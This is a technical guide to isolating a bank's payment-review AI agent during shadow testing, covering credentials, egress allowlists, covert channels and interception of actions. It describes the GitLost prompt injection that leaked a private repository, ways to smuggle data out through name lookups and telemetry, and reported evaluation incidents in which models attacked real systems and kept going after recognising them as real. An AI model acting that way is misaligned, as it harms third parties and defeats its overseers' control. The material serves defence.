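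The simplest remedy is to run a second copy of the helper without write permission. If the bank can't do that, the helper can pass on the agent's identity with each request, and the case-file system can require both accounts to have permission. A capability would also work, but if it is sent as text in a web request, anyone who copies it can use it, so it needs the same protection as a customer's bearer token.

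### When read access is enough to do harm

A scope is a named set of permissions, and it can allow more than its name suggests. In Kafka, a program needs a permission called "read" to join a group of readers, so a shadow system that has it for every group can join the live system's group and take payment messages meant for the live system. In PostgreSQL, a query that looks like a read can call a stored function that changes data. Some functions run with their owner's permissions instead of the caller's, so the shadow system could use them to make changes that its own credentials don't allow, a problem known as a confused deputy. Read access to a mailbox is riskier still if the mailbox receives password-reset links, because the shadow system could use them to take over accounts.

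A permission's name can also make it look more dangerous than it is. GitHub's automation system has a permission called "id-token: write", which, according to GitHub, cannot change anything in a repository. It lets a job request a short-lived token for logging in to an outside cloud service. The risk depends on what that service lets the job do, which can't be inferred from the permission's name.

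An agent with read access can also leak data if it has somewhere to publish it. On 6 July 2026, Levi, a researcher at Noma Security, disclosed a case of this in GitHub Agentic Workflows, a feature in which an AI agent responds to events in a repository. Levi's *GitLost* describes a workflow that ran when an issue, which is a public report or request, was assigned to someone. The agent read the issue's title and text and could reply with a comment. It could also read the organisation's other repositories, including private ones.

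The researchers opened an issue in a public repository, wording it as a routine request from a sales executive and including instructions to the agent. The agent fetched a file from a private repository and posted its contents as a public comment. An attacker would have needed no password, no access to the organisation and no programming skill. GitHub had guardrails against this kind of leak, but the researchers varied their wording until the model complied. GitHub also keeps the agent read-only and has a separate job do the writing, but the workflow allowed posting a comment.

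GitLost is another confused deputy attack, with the AI agent as the deputy. The stranger who wrote the issue couldn't read the private repository, so he got the agent to read it. The demonstration used test repositories, so it shows that the leak was possible, not how many organisations were exposed. Noma also sells security products for AI agents. Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) calls the workflow misconfigured, and an agent without access to other repositories would have had nothing private to post. But because reading sounds harmless, it is easy to make the mistake of giving an agent broad read access.

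An earlier attack on a different GitHub tool worked in much the same way. Willison, in *GitHub MCP Exploited*, attributes it to a "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to malicious instructions, and a way to send information out. The payment-review agent can't avoid the first two, because it has to read customers' records and strangers' messages. So the bank has to control where the agent's output goes and how much private data it can reach at once.

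IT Magazine's *GitLost* lists Noma's four recommendations. Two, keeping permissions to a minimum and restricting what an agent may post publicly, can be enforced outside the model. The other two are never treating users' text as trusted commands and separating that text from the agent's instructions before it reaches the model. Both are worth doing, but they depend at least partly on how the model interprets what it reads.

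### An access policy for the payment-review agent

The bank could write the agent's permissions as follows:

```
 1  account: payment-agent-2
 2  optional groups: none
 3  accept logins from: the agent's own machine
 4  credential: one per payment; names one card; expires in 5 minutes
 5  allow read: card-history replica, for the card in the credential
 6  allow read: copied notes and messages, for the card in the credential
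 7  allow call: approved language model
 8  allow call: interception point
 9  deny: create, change, delete or send, on any live system
10  deny: switching to another account
11  deny: changing any permission
12  anything else: refuse
13  check: every request, at the system that receives it
14  who may edit this policy: the security team
```

Line 1 gives the agent its own account. The account name doesn't include the word "shadow", because the agent may see the name in an error message and could respond differently if it knew its actions had no effect. Line 2 keeps the account out of optional groups, and line 3 makes a stolen credential useless on any other machine.

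Line 4 ties each credential to one payment. The small program that reads the payment stream has its own account. For each payment, it asks the bank's identity service for a new credential, which it then passes to the agent. Five minutes should be enough for a slow language model to finish.

Lines 5 and 6 limit the agent to records about the card under review, so a hostile message from one customer can't make it fetch another customer's history, the kind of leak GitLost demonstrated. The limit also hides some fraud that only shows up across many cards, such as one phone using 14 of them in a week. The bank can add that count to the payment data without opening the other customers' records to the agent.

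Line 7 permits calls to one approved model, through a key with its own spending limit. Line 8 lets the agent submit its proposed actions to the interception point. Because the interception point can write where the agent can't, it could become a confused deputy. The bank should let the interception point write only to the shadow system's log.

Line 9 explicitly denies the agent access to the three action tools. In systems that support such a rule, the denial overrides any later grant. Line 10 stops the agent's account from taking on another account's role. It can't stop the agent from logging in with a password it found in a case note, because the receiving system would treat that as an ordinary login by the password's owner. The other accounts need their own version of line 3 to block logins from the agent's machine. Line 11 stops the agent from widening its own access.

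Line 12 is the default-deny rule. Line 13 makes each receiving system check every request instead of trusting the agent's program or an earlier approval. Line 14 keeps the project team from loosening the rules when a deadline is close.

Probably no single product enforces all 14 lines. Engineers have to translate them into settings for the database, the card system, the mail server and everything else the agent can reach, and test that each one blocks what it should.

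### What six national agencies recommend

In May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate issued *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* jointly with CISA and the National Security Agency in the United States and the national cybersecurity centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guidance treats privileges as a key concern because an agent's permissions determine how much damage it can do.

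One of its scenarios is a confused deputy. An organisation gives a purchasing agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews the permissions only once, at launch. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, then changes contracts and approves payments through the agent. The audit logs look normal because a trusted account made every change. In another scenario, a customer-support agent keeps relying on permission decisions made at startup. An attacker who has taken over one of its components can then use account-management functions that should have required a new check each time.

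The agencies recommend giving each agent its own identity and keys, and keeping a register of approved agents so that systems can refuse any others. Credentials should expire when the job is done, and a central service should check authorisation for every request. Agents should not be able to change their own privileges or write to logs. The bank's policy follows most of this advice but doesn't include a register, which a bank with dozens of agents would need to find accounts left over from finished trials.

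The guidance draws on the agencies' expertise and invented scenarios, and does not measure how much each control reduces the risk. It also advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which on a strict reading would rule out payment review. Shadow mode removes much of the risk from the agent's actions, but the customer data the agent reads is as sensitive as in live use.

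### Does a separate account make the test less realistic?

An engineer might object that an agent with restricted credentials may not behave as it would in live use, when it would have permission to block cards. If the card system refuses its requests during the trial, the agent may try again, choose a different action or give up, and the bank would be recording its response to an error message.

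Refusals can also make an agent less safe. In the screenshot leaks, GitHub offered no way to attach images from the command line, where coding agents work. Glow Labs reproduced the problem with Claude Code, which decided it had to host the images elsewhere and created a new public repository for them. An agent that can't block a card might similarly look for another way to stop the payment.

Most of this goes away if the agent never sees the refusal. Its three action tools send their requests to the interception point, which can return a realistic reply, so the agent carries on as though the action had worked. The denial on its account applies only if a request bypasses the interception point. The bank should investigate every such request, because either the setup is faulty or the agent has found another route.

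The bank should also give the agent the same read permissions it would have in live use. Its trial results will look too good if it has more access than that, and too poor if it has less. The agent should have its own account in both the trial and live use, so sharing the existing fraud system's account wouldn't make the test more realistic.

The agent may also work out that it is being tested, which is a harder problem. The agencies warn that agents based on language models may change their behaviour during an evaluation, though they don't say how often. A neutral account name and realistic replies remove some clues, but others will remain, such as new purchases on a card that was supposedly blocked an hour earlier. Giving the agent real permission to block cards would remove that clue, but it would also let an untested system block real cards.

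Restricted credentials also leave the live permissions untested. A key that works in the trial may fail on the first day of live use because someone forgot to grant the right to block cards. The bank can test the permissions in staging too, then grant them one at a time in the live system, starting with case notes because they are the easiest to correct.

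## Separating the shadow system's network from live services

The payment-review agent's access policy works only where the receiving system checks which account sent a request, and some systems don't. Many companies run an internal mail relay, a server that sends email for printers, scanners and old programs, and let any machine on the office network use it without logging in. If the agent's machine is on that network, it can send email through the relay even though its account isn't allowed to. Internal administration pages and test databases are often open too, because their owners assumed that only the right people could reach them.

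A network limit blocks the connection before the relay receives anything. It also prevents the agent from using a leaked credential, such as an analyst's password in a case note, if the agent can't reach any machine that accepts it. The bank still needs the credential limits, because a network rule that lets the agent reach the card-history database usually allows changes as well as queries.

Network rules can also constrain a program that is more sophisticated than the rules themselves. In *Safe AI Evaluation* (2026), Lu, a researcher at Australia's science agency CSIRO, points out that a rule can block the public internet without any analysis of how an agent plans to complete its task. Lu adds that some safety conditions are harder to check.

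### Building the boundary

The bank first puts the shadow system in a separate cloud account or, if the system runs in the bank's own data centre, in a separate network segment, which is a group of machines that can reach others only through a firewall. Machines on a shared network can often connect to each other by default. This is true in Kubernetes, where engineers restrict connections by writing a network policy. But Kubernetes accepts the policy even if the installed network software can't enforce it, and then the policy appears in the settings but blocks nothing.

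The next step is default-deny egress, which means blocking all outgoing connections except those a rule allows. Firewalls often block incoming connections but allow all outgoing ones. In Amazon's cloud, for example, a new security group (the firewall rules around a machine) does this until someone deletes its default outbound rule. The bank has to block outgoing traffic over both IPv4 and IPv6, the two versions of internet addressing, because a rule for one doesn't cover the other.

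Blocking only the bank's own live services would not be enough. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, ran 122 tests of AI agents' hacking skills on virtual machines that separated the agents from the rest of its infrastructure. It left internet access on to match what a human attacker would have. Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents targeted real people and organisations during cyber tests* reports that agents took unsanctioned action on the internet in 10 of those tests. In the worst case, an agent invented online identities to pressure the maintainer of an open-source project into accepting malicious code, but the maintainer refused. The separation protected only AISI's own systems. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and tightened its controls on internet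 access before resuming.

The bank then adds a short list of exceptions, known as an allowlist. Each entry should name the component that may connect, the destination and the port (the number that identifies a service at that destination). An entry for "the internal network" would allow most of the connections that the segment was meant to block. An entry for a large cloud storage service is nearly as bad, because it may cover every customer's storage there, not just the bank's.

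All permitted traffic should pass through a gateway, a program that makes outside connections for the segment and logs them. The agent's machine must have no other route out. Engineers often use a setting to direct a program to the gateway, but if the program ignores it and no firewall rule blocks the traffic, the traffic goes straight to the internet. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* reports that in October 2026 three US agencies recommended restricting traffic with strict allowlists and routing it through a monitored gateway.

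Because most traffic is encrypted, a simple gateway can log where data went and how much was sent, but not what it contained. If one address serves both harmless and harmful requests, the gateway has to decrypt each request, inspect it and encrypt it again. The gateway then handles customers' data in readable form, so the bank has to protect the gateway as carefully as the database.

Name lookups need their own control. Before a program connects to a named destination, it asks a name server for the numeric address. That query may be passed on to a server run by the name's owner, so a program can send out a short message by putting it in the name, even if the firewall blocks the connection itself. To prevent this, the gateway can do all the lookups, and only for names on the allowlist. In Amazon's cloud, ordinary firewall rules don't apply to the built-in name service, so the bank has to filter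 it separately or turn it off.

The last part is the inbound feed, a separate subscription to the bank's event stream that supplies the agent with payment events. A subscriber has to connect to the stream and send messages back, such as a record of how far it has read, so placing it inside the segment would require a route out to a live service. The bank should run the subscriber, a small program, on the live side and have it push each event into a queue inside the segment. The firewall then allows connections from the live side to the queue and refuses any that start in the segment.

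If the queue fills, the program should drop events instead of waiting, so that a slow agent can't delay the live side. It should also number the events. A jump from 1,041 to 1,045 then shows that three payments are missing. Without numbers, the agent's log would look complete even though it was missing payments, mostly from the busiest minutes.

### One-way gateways

This feed is one-way in that the live side starts every connection, but acknowledgements, the short messages confirming that data arrived, still travel back. A hardware one-way gateway, or data diode, removes even those. It is typically an optical fibre with a light source at one end and only a receiver at the other, so no wrong setting, software bug or stolen password can send data back through it.

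Ordinary internet connections stall without acknowledgements, which a one-way link can't carry back from the receiver, so a computer on the sending side has to generate them. The receiver also can't request missing data, so the link sends data more than once or adds error-correcting information.

The bigger drawback is that the shadow system can't request data from the live side, so the bank would have to push a copy of every card's history through the gateway in case the agent needed it. A hosted language model would also need a separate two-way internet connection, which would leave open the most worrying route for customer data to leak. For payment review, a firewall and restricted credentials are the better choice.

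A data diode is worth its cost where a single wrong command could injure people or damage equipment and the shadow system only needs to watch. A model that shadows the operators of a water-treatment plant could run entirely on the receiving side of the diode, where it would get sensor readings but have no physical route to the pumps. People should review its output away from the control room, because operators who saw it could act on it and so let the model affect the plant despite the diode.

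Operators of such plants may already have to plan for separation. iTnews' *ASD to critical infra* reports that the Australian Signals Directorate wants them to be able to run essential services for three months while disconnected from other systems and the internet. A directorate official called full isolation "probably the last measure of resilience", to follow a series of smaller reductions in exposure. A shadow system behind a data diode wouldn't complicate that plan, because the plant doesn't depend on the system's output.

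### An allowlist for the payment-review agent

The interception point and the copied customer messages can sit inside the segment, which leaves about five outside destinations. For each one, the bank should ask whether the agent can write through it, and whether it can relay a message to somewhere the agent can't reach directly. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, gives a rule for the second question. If a confined program (one barred from passing information to anyone but its caller) calls an untrusted program, the called program must be confined too.

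| Destination | Can it carry a write? | Can it relay a message? | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model provider | Yes, if it stores requests or accepts files | Yes, through built-in tools | Only the bank's key; text requests only; built-in tools off |
| Read replica | Not to its own tables | Yes, if it can connect to other databases | Remove those links; give the replica its own egress rules |
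| Log store | Yes, by design | Yes, through anything that reads the logs | Only the interception point may add records; no live system may read them |
| Package mirror | Yes, if it accepts uploads | Yes, if it contacts the internet or other systems install the uploads | Downloads only, from a fixed list |
| Telemetry service | Yes, by design | Yes, through alerts and automatic responses | Separate project; fixed numeric fields; alerts to the trial team only |

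All of the model provider's customers use the same address, so an allowlist entry can't limit the agent to the bank's account. Hostile text could contain a key to someone else's account at the same provider, and any data the agent sent with that key would go to that account. The gateway should remove any key from the agent's request and attach the bank's own. The agent then never holds the bank's key and can't leak it.

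Some databases have add-ons that open connections to other databases. In PostgreSQL, a query on a read-only replica could use such an add-on to write to another database on the bank's network. The agent's firewall wouldn't block this, because the connection starts from the replica.

Besides limiting which programs can read the log store, operators should use a viewer that displays logged text as plain characters. If the viewer loads images or links from that text, opening a record makes the analyst's computer contact an outside website.

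A package mirror is a local store of the software libraries that programs install. Lu uses a shared package service as an example of a hidden message channel, because one agent can upload a message there and another can fetch it. Some mirrors also fetch missing packages from the internet, which sends the requested package's name to an outside server. It is safest to install all packages before the trial starts and remove the mirror from the list, though each security update then requires rebuilding the system.

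A telemetry service collects measurements such as error counts and response times. If the agent reports to the same project as the live fraud system, a burst of agent errors could alert the on-call engineer or trigger an automatic rollback of the live system. Free-text error messages can also expose customers' details to an outside vendor, so the bank should allow only numbers in fixed fields.

These entries apply to separate components. The agent needs the model provider and the replica, while only the build process needs the package mirror. If the gateway enforces this separation, an attacker who takes over the agent through a hostile message can reach two destinations instead of five.

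### Tools that run on the provider's network

Some language model providers offer built-in tools, such as web search, code execution and connections to other companies' services. When the bank's program sends a request with web search turned on, the provider's computers run the search, give the results to the model and return a finished answer. Only one encrypted connection to a permitted address passes through the bank's firewall, so the firewall's egress rules don't apply to the search.

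A search query could include a customer's name, and opening a link from a customer's message is as risky on the provider's machine as on the bank's. Connections to outside services carry the most risk, because the provider may act in those services with credentials the bank supplied for another purpose. An agent could then send email through a connected mailbox even if it has no route to the mail server.

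The bank should turn these tools off in its account with the provider. The gateway should also reject any request to use one, so that they stay off even if the agent's code or the provider's defaults change. If the agent will need web search in live use, the bank can run the search itself and route it through the gateway, which can restrict the sites the search reaches.

The provider may put its own firewall around code execution, but the bank can't set or inspect it and has to rely on the provider's description. In 2026, several organisations learned that such a description can be wrong.

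### When the limit existed only in the prompt

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) is about security evaluations, not shadow deployments. Anthropic had given its Claude models capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The models ran without the filters used on the public versions.

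According to the prompt, the environment was a simulation with no internet access. But because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the partner company whose environments Anthropic used, the machines were connected to the internet without either company knowing.

Anthropic began a review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken out of a test environment. It stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day. The review covered 141,006 runs in which a model could have obtained internet access, and it found three incidents across six runs, the earliest from April:

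- In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching its fictional target and attacked a real company with the same name, gaining access to a database with several hundred rows of production data. In all four, the model recognised at some point that the system was real, and carried on.
- In one run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, one of them at a security company, whose credentials the model then used to get further in.
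- In one run, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

The models exploited basic security flaws, including weak passwords and services that required no login, so restricting the models' own accounts would have done little to stop them. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached hadn't noticed the intrusions.

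Anthropic's models also had no barrier to break through, as a correction to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* points out. OpenAI's models, by contrast, got out by exploiting a previously unknown flaw. An enforced default-deny rule would have stopped the Anthropic incidents, but a flaw in the software that enforces such a rule can defeat it. July guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) recommends several overlapping layers of control for this kind of system.

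The incidents are no guide to how often a payment-review agent would misbehave, because nobody asks such an agent to break into anything. They are relevant to shadow mode because a stated limit was not enforced. Two experienced organisations believed for months, across many runs, that a restriction was in place when it was not. Mint reports that OpenAI found a similar misconfiguration in another evaluation involving the same partner, Irregular, where GPT-5.6 Sol exploited a real website after being told in a prompt that there was no internet access.

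The false statement may also have made the outcome worse. The models treated real systems as part of the exercise, and Anthropic thinks they might have behaved differently if the prompt had said they had internet access. Similarly, if a bank tells its agent that nothing it does will take effect and the isolation then fails, the agent has a reason to think that blocking a card is harmless.

### Whether the models were also at fault

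In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, in which a model doesn't act as its developers intend. It revised this view in a later alignment assessment, which also added a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems. The four incidents involved seven runs in total. The first review had relied on an automated search that missed a set of transcripts. A wider scan of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as severe.

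The assessment identifies biased reasoning and recklessness as faults in the models. Biased reasoning means interpreting evidence in whatever way justifies continuing, and recklessness means being willing to risk harm to complete a task. To test for these, the researchers re-ran the models from chosen points in the transcripts and changed the evidence the models saw. Clearer signs that the internet was real made Mythos 5 more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 went ahead with the attack much less often when it saw clues that it was unauthorised. The research model's decision to stop may have been luck, because it kept attacking in most of the re-runs.

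In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about applying these rates to the real world.

Anthropic still believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been cut off from the internet as intended, so the operational explanation still holds in part. But the assessment weakens the idea that a well-behaved model will notice a broken boundary and stop. One of the company's automated monitors, which checks a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated. A firewall rule avoids this problem because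 it blocks traffic without anyone having to judge whether the destination is real.

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Securing AI testing environments*, published in November 2026, likewise warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. It advises organisations to work out beforehand how an agent could misuse its tools, permissions or network access, to use short-lived credentials that they can quickly revoke, and to test their emergency shutdown procedures. The guidance covers tests of AI in cybersecurity work, especially tests where agents can run code or use networks, and excludes production environments. A shadow system is a test that runs on production data, so the bank can apply the advice only by analogy.

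### The confinement problem

Even a correctly enforced boundary doesn't stop all communication. Lampson asked how to run an untrusted program on private data without letting it pass that data to anyone else. He called this the confinement problem and sorted the possible leaks into three groups. Storage channels are files or other records that the program can write and an outsider can read. Legitimate channels, such as the bill for the program's services, carry information for a proper reason, but the program could hide a message in them. Covert channels were never meant to carry information. For example, a program can alternate between heavy and light use of a shared computer, and another program can read the pattern from changes in the machine's speed.

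Forbidding the program to call any other program would be sufficient in theory, but Lampson considered the rule "quite impractical", because even ordinary requests to the operating system can leak information. He proposed that the program's caller fix in advance everything an observer could see, including the bill and the load on the machine. The system might then have to slow the program down or generate false activity to match what the caller had fixed. According to lecture slides from Purdue University, Steven Lipner concluded in a 1975 reply that storage and legitimate channels could be closed with little overhead, but closing covert ones carried an unreasonable performance penalty.

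Lampson's less demanding alternative is to accept some leakage and limit its rate. Suppose the agent's segment may send one telemetry record a minute, containing a whole number from 0 to 15. Each record carries four bits, which adds up to 5,760 bits a day. A 16-digit card number takes 54 bits, or 14 records, so the channel could carry about 100 card numbers a day to someone who could read the telemetry and knew how the numbers were encoded. Cutting the rate to one record an hour would reduce that to fewer than two a day, but the bank could learn of a fault up to an hour late.

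Lampson also requires a confined program to keep nothing in memory from one call to the next. The bank can follow this rule by starting a fresh copy of the agent for each payment, so it can't carry one customer's details into another's case.

For shadow mode, the remaining covert channels threaten privacy more than they threaten the live system. A pattern in the agent's processor use can't block a card unless some program or person outside the segment reads it and acts on it. The bank can reduce the risk further by running the agent on dedicated hardware. Far more information can leak through the model provider, which receives the details of every payment in plain text, and no firewall setting controls what the provider does with them.

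## Capturing outputs before they take effect

Credential and network limits can stop the payment-review agent from blocking a card, but they don't show the bank what the agent was trying to do, and the agent gets an error. The interception point solves both problems by recording each proposed action instead of carrying it out, then sending back a reply so that the agent can take its next step.

### What makes an interception point reliable

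The usual requirements come from a study for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, assumed that one of those people was malicious and could run any program he liked. The study proposed a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what that program may do. A reference monitor needs three properties:

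1. Every attempt goes through it. If some programs can skip the check, they become part of the security mechanism and have to meet the same requirements.
2. The programs it restrains cannot alter it.
3. It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

Anderson showed that GCOS III, a commercial operating system of the time, did not meet these requirements. The hardware checked that each user's program stayed within its own area of memory, but it suspended this check while the operating system did something on the program's behalf, such as reading a file. This violated the first requirement. Treating the whole operating system as the monitor violated the third, because at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions it was too large. Testers had also broken into the system several times, so it could not reliably protect itself.

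In shadow mode, an interception point can be much simpler than a general reference monitor because it never has to decide which actions to let through. It can be a short program with no code for blocking cards or sending emails. Monitors for live agents are more complex. The one in *Agenra* (2026) checks each tool call against a set of rules, and its core functions have proofs in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics. *Agenra* acknowledges that even a proven monitor can't enforce a rule missing from its policy. The shadow-mode rule, "record everything and carry out nothing", has no exceptions to get wrong, but it works only if every action reaches the interception point.

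### Four places to put it

The weakest place to stop an action is the model's own instructions, for example a line in the prompt that tells the agent to describe its actions without taking them. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026), which compares agents with operating systems, explains that hostile text can override such a rule, however carefully it is worded, because both reach the model in the same input. The model can also break the rule by mistake.

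Application code is a better place to capture actions, because it works whether or not the model follows its instructions. An engineer can rewrite the agent's `block_card` function to log the call instead of blocking the card. This fails if a colleague later adds a fourth action tool and forgets to make the same change. It also fails if the agent can run its own code, because the agent could call the card system directly or edit the function. The check and the agent share one program, which breaks Anderson's second requirement.

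A tool gateway is a separate program that receives all the agent's tool calls. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026), a study of agents that leak data through tool calls, puts its monitor there, after the model has filled in a call's details and before the tool runs. The monitor takes each tool's destination from a fixed registration, so the model can't redirect a call by writing a different address. It also rejects unregistered tools. The agent can't edit a gateway on another machine, but it may get around the gateway, for example by using a leaked password and an open network path to the card system. For this reason, *Ring-0 by Default* calls placement outside the model necessary but not sufficient. The gateway also fails if an engineer leaves one tool pointed at the real service.

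The last place to intercept an output is the target service, such as the card system. If the service refuses requests from the agent's account, it stops them whichever route they took. It doesn't stop a request that arrives under another account, through a confused deputy or a stolen credential. The target service is also a poor place to record proposals, because each service would need extra code for the trial, and a bug in that code could affect real customers.

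The bank should therefore record proposals at the gateway and refuse them at the target, so that each control backs up the other.

### One captured action

Suppose the agent reviews a €310 payment to an electronics shop, on a card used for three very small payments in the past minute. This pattern suggests that a thief is testing the card, so the agent decides to block it.

The model writes a call to `block_card` with a card number and a reason, and the agent's program sends the call to the interception point. The interception point then checks, as the real tool would, that the tool exists, that every required field is present and that each value is of the right type. It should also check that the card is the one under review, because a card number can come from a trusted source and still belong to the wrong customer. *ConfGuard* (2026) shows why this kind of additional check helps for agents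 that plan machine maintenance. It checks whether a value is physically plausible for the machine, whereas most monitors check where the value came from and which tool may receive it.

If a call fails these checks, the interception point should still record it and return the error the real tool would give. The bank especially needs to know if the system tried to block the wrong card.

The interception point writes its record before it replies. If it can't write the record, it returns a temporary error and never passes the call on. For this payment, the record might look like this:

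```
proposal:       70412-1
payment event:  70412
event received: 16 Nov, 14:02:07.3
call received:  16 Nov, 14:02:15.8
tool:           block_card
arguments:      card 7731, reason "card testing"
checks:         passed
inputs:         event format 12; card history as of 14:02:05
agent:          build 2.4, prompt 31, model version fixed
reply:          simulated, "card 7731 blocked"
```

The two times show that the agent took 8.5 seconds. If the bank has to answer the shop within two seconds, the block would have come too late for this payment, though it could have stopped the next one. The input line shows which data the agent had, so the bank can tell a bad decision from a reasonable one based on old data. The bank needs the agent line because changing the prompt halfway through the trial makes a different system, and the bank shouldn't mix the two sets of results.

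The bank can't reliably reconstruct these details afterwards, because card histories change and engineers replace prompts. GitHub's *Safe Rollout* likewise advises teams to save a prediction when the agent makes it instead of reconstructing it from logs.

The log also needs a record when the agent decides to do nothing. Otherwise, a payment the agent approved looks the same as a payment it crashed on.

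### What to tell the agent

After recording the call, the interception point has to send something back, and the reply affects what the agent does next.

| Reply | Likely next step | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal: "permission denied" | The agent retries, tries something else or gives up | The bank records a reaction to an error that wouldn't occur in live use |
| Bare success: "done" | The agent emails the customer that it has blocked her card | A later lookup shows the card as active |
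| Simulated result: "card 7731 blocked", with later lookups to match | The agent continues much as it would in live use | The simulation may differ from the real card system |
| Receipt: "request recorded" | The agent moves on, or waits for confirmation | Realistic only if the live tool also queues its work |

A refusal is the simplest reply to a captured action and the least useful. A bare success message lets the agent continue, but its next step may reveal that the action had no effect. For example, if the agent tries to block a card and then looks it up to confirm, the replica still shows the card as active, and the agent may try again or report a fault.

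A simulated result avoids this. The stub records card 7731 as blocked and changes the result of any later lookup for the same payment to match. It should delete the record when the agent finishes, or the simulated block will affect the next payment.

The stub is then a small model of the card system, and its replies can be wrong. The real system might reject the request because the live fraud system has already blocked the card, or it might time out. If the stub always reports success, engineers never see how the agent handles such errors. They can set the stub's error rate from the real system's logs. If one block request in 200 times out in production, the stub can time out equally often. Even so, everything the agent does after a stub reply depends partly on that reply, so the bank has to keep this in mind when it scores the results.

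A trial can invent less by returning only a receipt for each request. According to GitHub's *Safe Outputs*, the company's agents get an identifier for each write they request, which confirms only that the system recorded the request. GitHub performs the write after the agent has finished, even in live use, so a trial can return the same kind of receipt without pretending anything happened. However, the agent then can't check its own work or respond to a failure. This is acceptable for case notes and perhaps for emails, but an agent trying to block a card may need to know whether the block failed so that it can try another way of stopping a thief.

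### How GitHub separates proposals from writes

GitHub Agentic Workflows, the feature attacked in the GitLost demonstration, is a well-documented example of an interception point. According to GitHub's *Under the hood*, the feature's designers assumed that an agent will try to read and change things it shouldn't, and will misuse legitimate channels. They therefore split each workflow into jobs, separate sets of steps with their own permissions. A workflow's author lists the kinds of writes the agent may request, and a compiler turns that list into the jobs.

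A run goes through these steps:

1. The agent job starts with read-only permissions. The agent works in a container, an isolated environment on the machine, behind a firewall. A proxy outside the container holds the key for the language model.
2. To request a write, the agent calls a tool such as `create_issue`. A gateway in another container checks the fields and adds the request to a file.
3. When the agent finishes, GitHub saves the file and passes it to the next job.
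4. A detection job has a second AI agent search the requests for leaked secrets, harmful code and signs of hostile instructions. This agent has no write permission.
5. If the requests pass, a separate job with write permission checks them again and carries them out. The job that creates issues gets permission to change issues but not code.

GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026) sets the order of the checks in the fifth step. (MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard way to connect language models to tools.) The job first checks the structure of each request, then the number of requests. If the agent asks for five new issues and the limit is three, the job rejects all five. The job then cleans the text, removes links to unapproved sites if the author has listed approved ones, checks that the request targets a permitted repository and resolves references between requests.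 It calls GitHub's own systems only after it has done all this.

The design does well on Anderson's first requirement. As GitHub's *Security Architecture* explains, even a fully compromised agent can't change a repository directly, because its job has no write permission.

It is less certain that GitHub's design meets the second requirement. The specification's diagram shows the gateway without access to GitHub's programming interface, but a later passage describes a gateway process that holds a GitHub token and uploads code. That process also reads folders that the agent can edit, so an agent could misdirect it by making a folder look like a different repository. GitHub's countermeasures include consulting a premade list of folders, but it accepts that some risk remains.

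The third requirement is probably the hardest for GitHub to meet, because the system supports dozens of types of write operation, including some to other companies' products, and each needs its own code. The bank's interception point covers three action tools and runs none of them.

The detection job should count only as an extra layer. By default it uses the same AI engine as the agent, according to GitHub's *Threat Detection*, and the workflow's author can turn it off. If the job fails to run, the workflow rightly stops without writing anything. But a monitor model still reads text that the agent controls, as *Ring-0 by Default* points out, so hostile text that fools the agent may also fool the monitor.

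None of these checks can detect whether a well-formed, permitted request is a bad idea. The specification states this limitation, and GitLost used a single permitted comment. GitHub's documents describe how the system should behave, and the specification is still a working draft. They give no figures for how many harmful requests the checks catch.

### From reports to direct writes

GitHub recommends giving an agent more freedom in four stages. First, the agent only produces reports. Second, in staged mode, it requests writes as usual, but GitHub skips them and shows a preview. Third, in what GitHub calls shadow evaluation, the agent's writes take effect in a repository that nobody depends on. Fourth, the agent writes to the production repository.

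Despite their names, GitHub's staged mode is closer to shadow mode in the usual sense than its shadow evaluation is, because staged mode shows what the agent would do, while shadow evaluation shows whether the writes work.

According to GitHub's *Staged Mode*, a preview of a new issue includes its title, text, labels and assignees. Maintainers can use the preview to judge whether the issue is worth creating, but not whether GitHub would accept it. In staged mode, requests meant for Jira, a project-tracking service, don't need a password and never leave GitHub, so a missing password or a misspelled project name could go unnoticed until the first live run.

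Staged mode also can't show what happens when two runs try to update the same item, or whether the code for preventing duplicates works. It can't test chains of dependent writes either, because a staged write doesn't count as a success, so any write that depends on it doesn't run.

The bank has the same gaps after its shadow run and has to fill them in staging. GitHub advises keeping a test target small and disposable, and treating production events and later human actions as the authoritative record. The bank should record who or what made each later change, because if an automated job closes a case overnight, that doesn't mean a person agreed with the agent.

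A preview can itself expose private data to outsiders. GitHub lists public workflow logs among the places where private data can leak. In staged mode, the GitLost agent would not have posted its comment, but the private file might have appeared in a preview that outsiders could read. The bank should protect captured emails and case notes as carefully as the customer records they came from.

### Why one software flag is a weak barrier

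Staged mode in GitHub's system is off by default. A setting for one kind of write overrides the general setting, so a workflow can have staged mode on and still post real comments. Authors can also add custom jobs, and each job has to check whether staged mode is on. A job that sends chat messages will send real ones during a preview if its author forgets this check.

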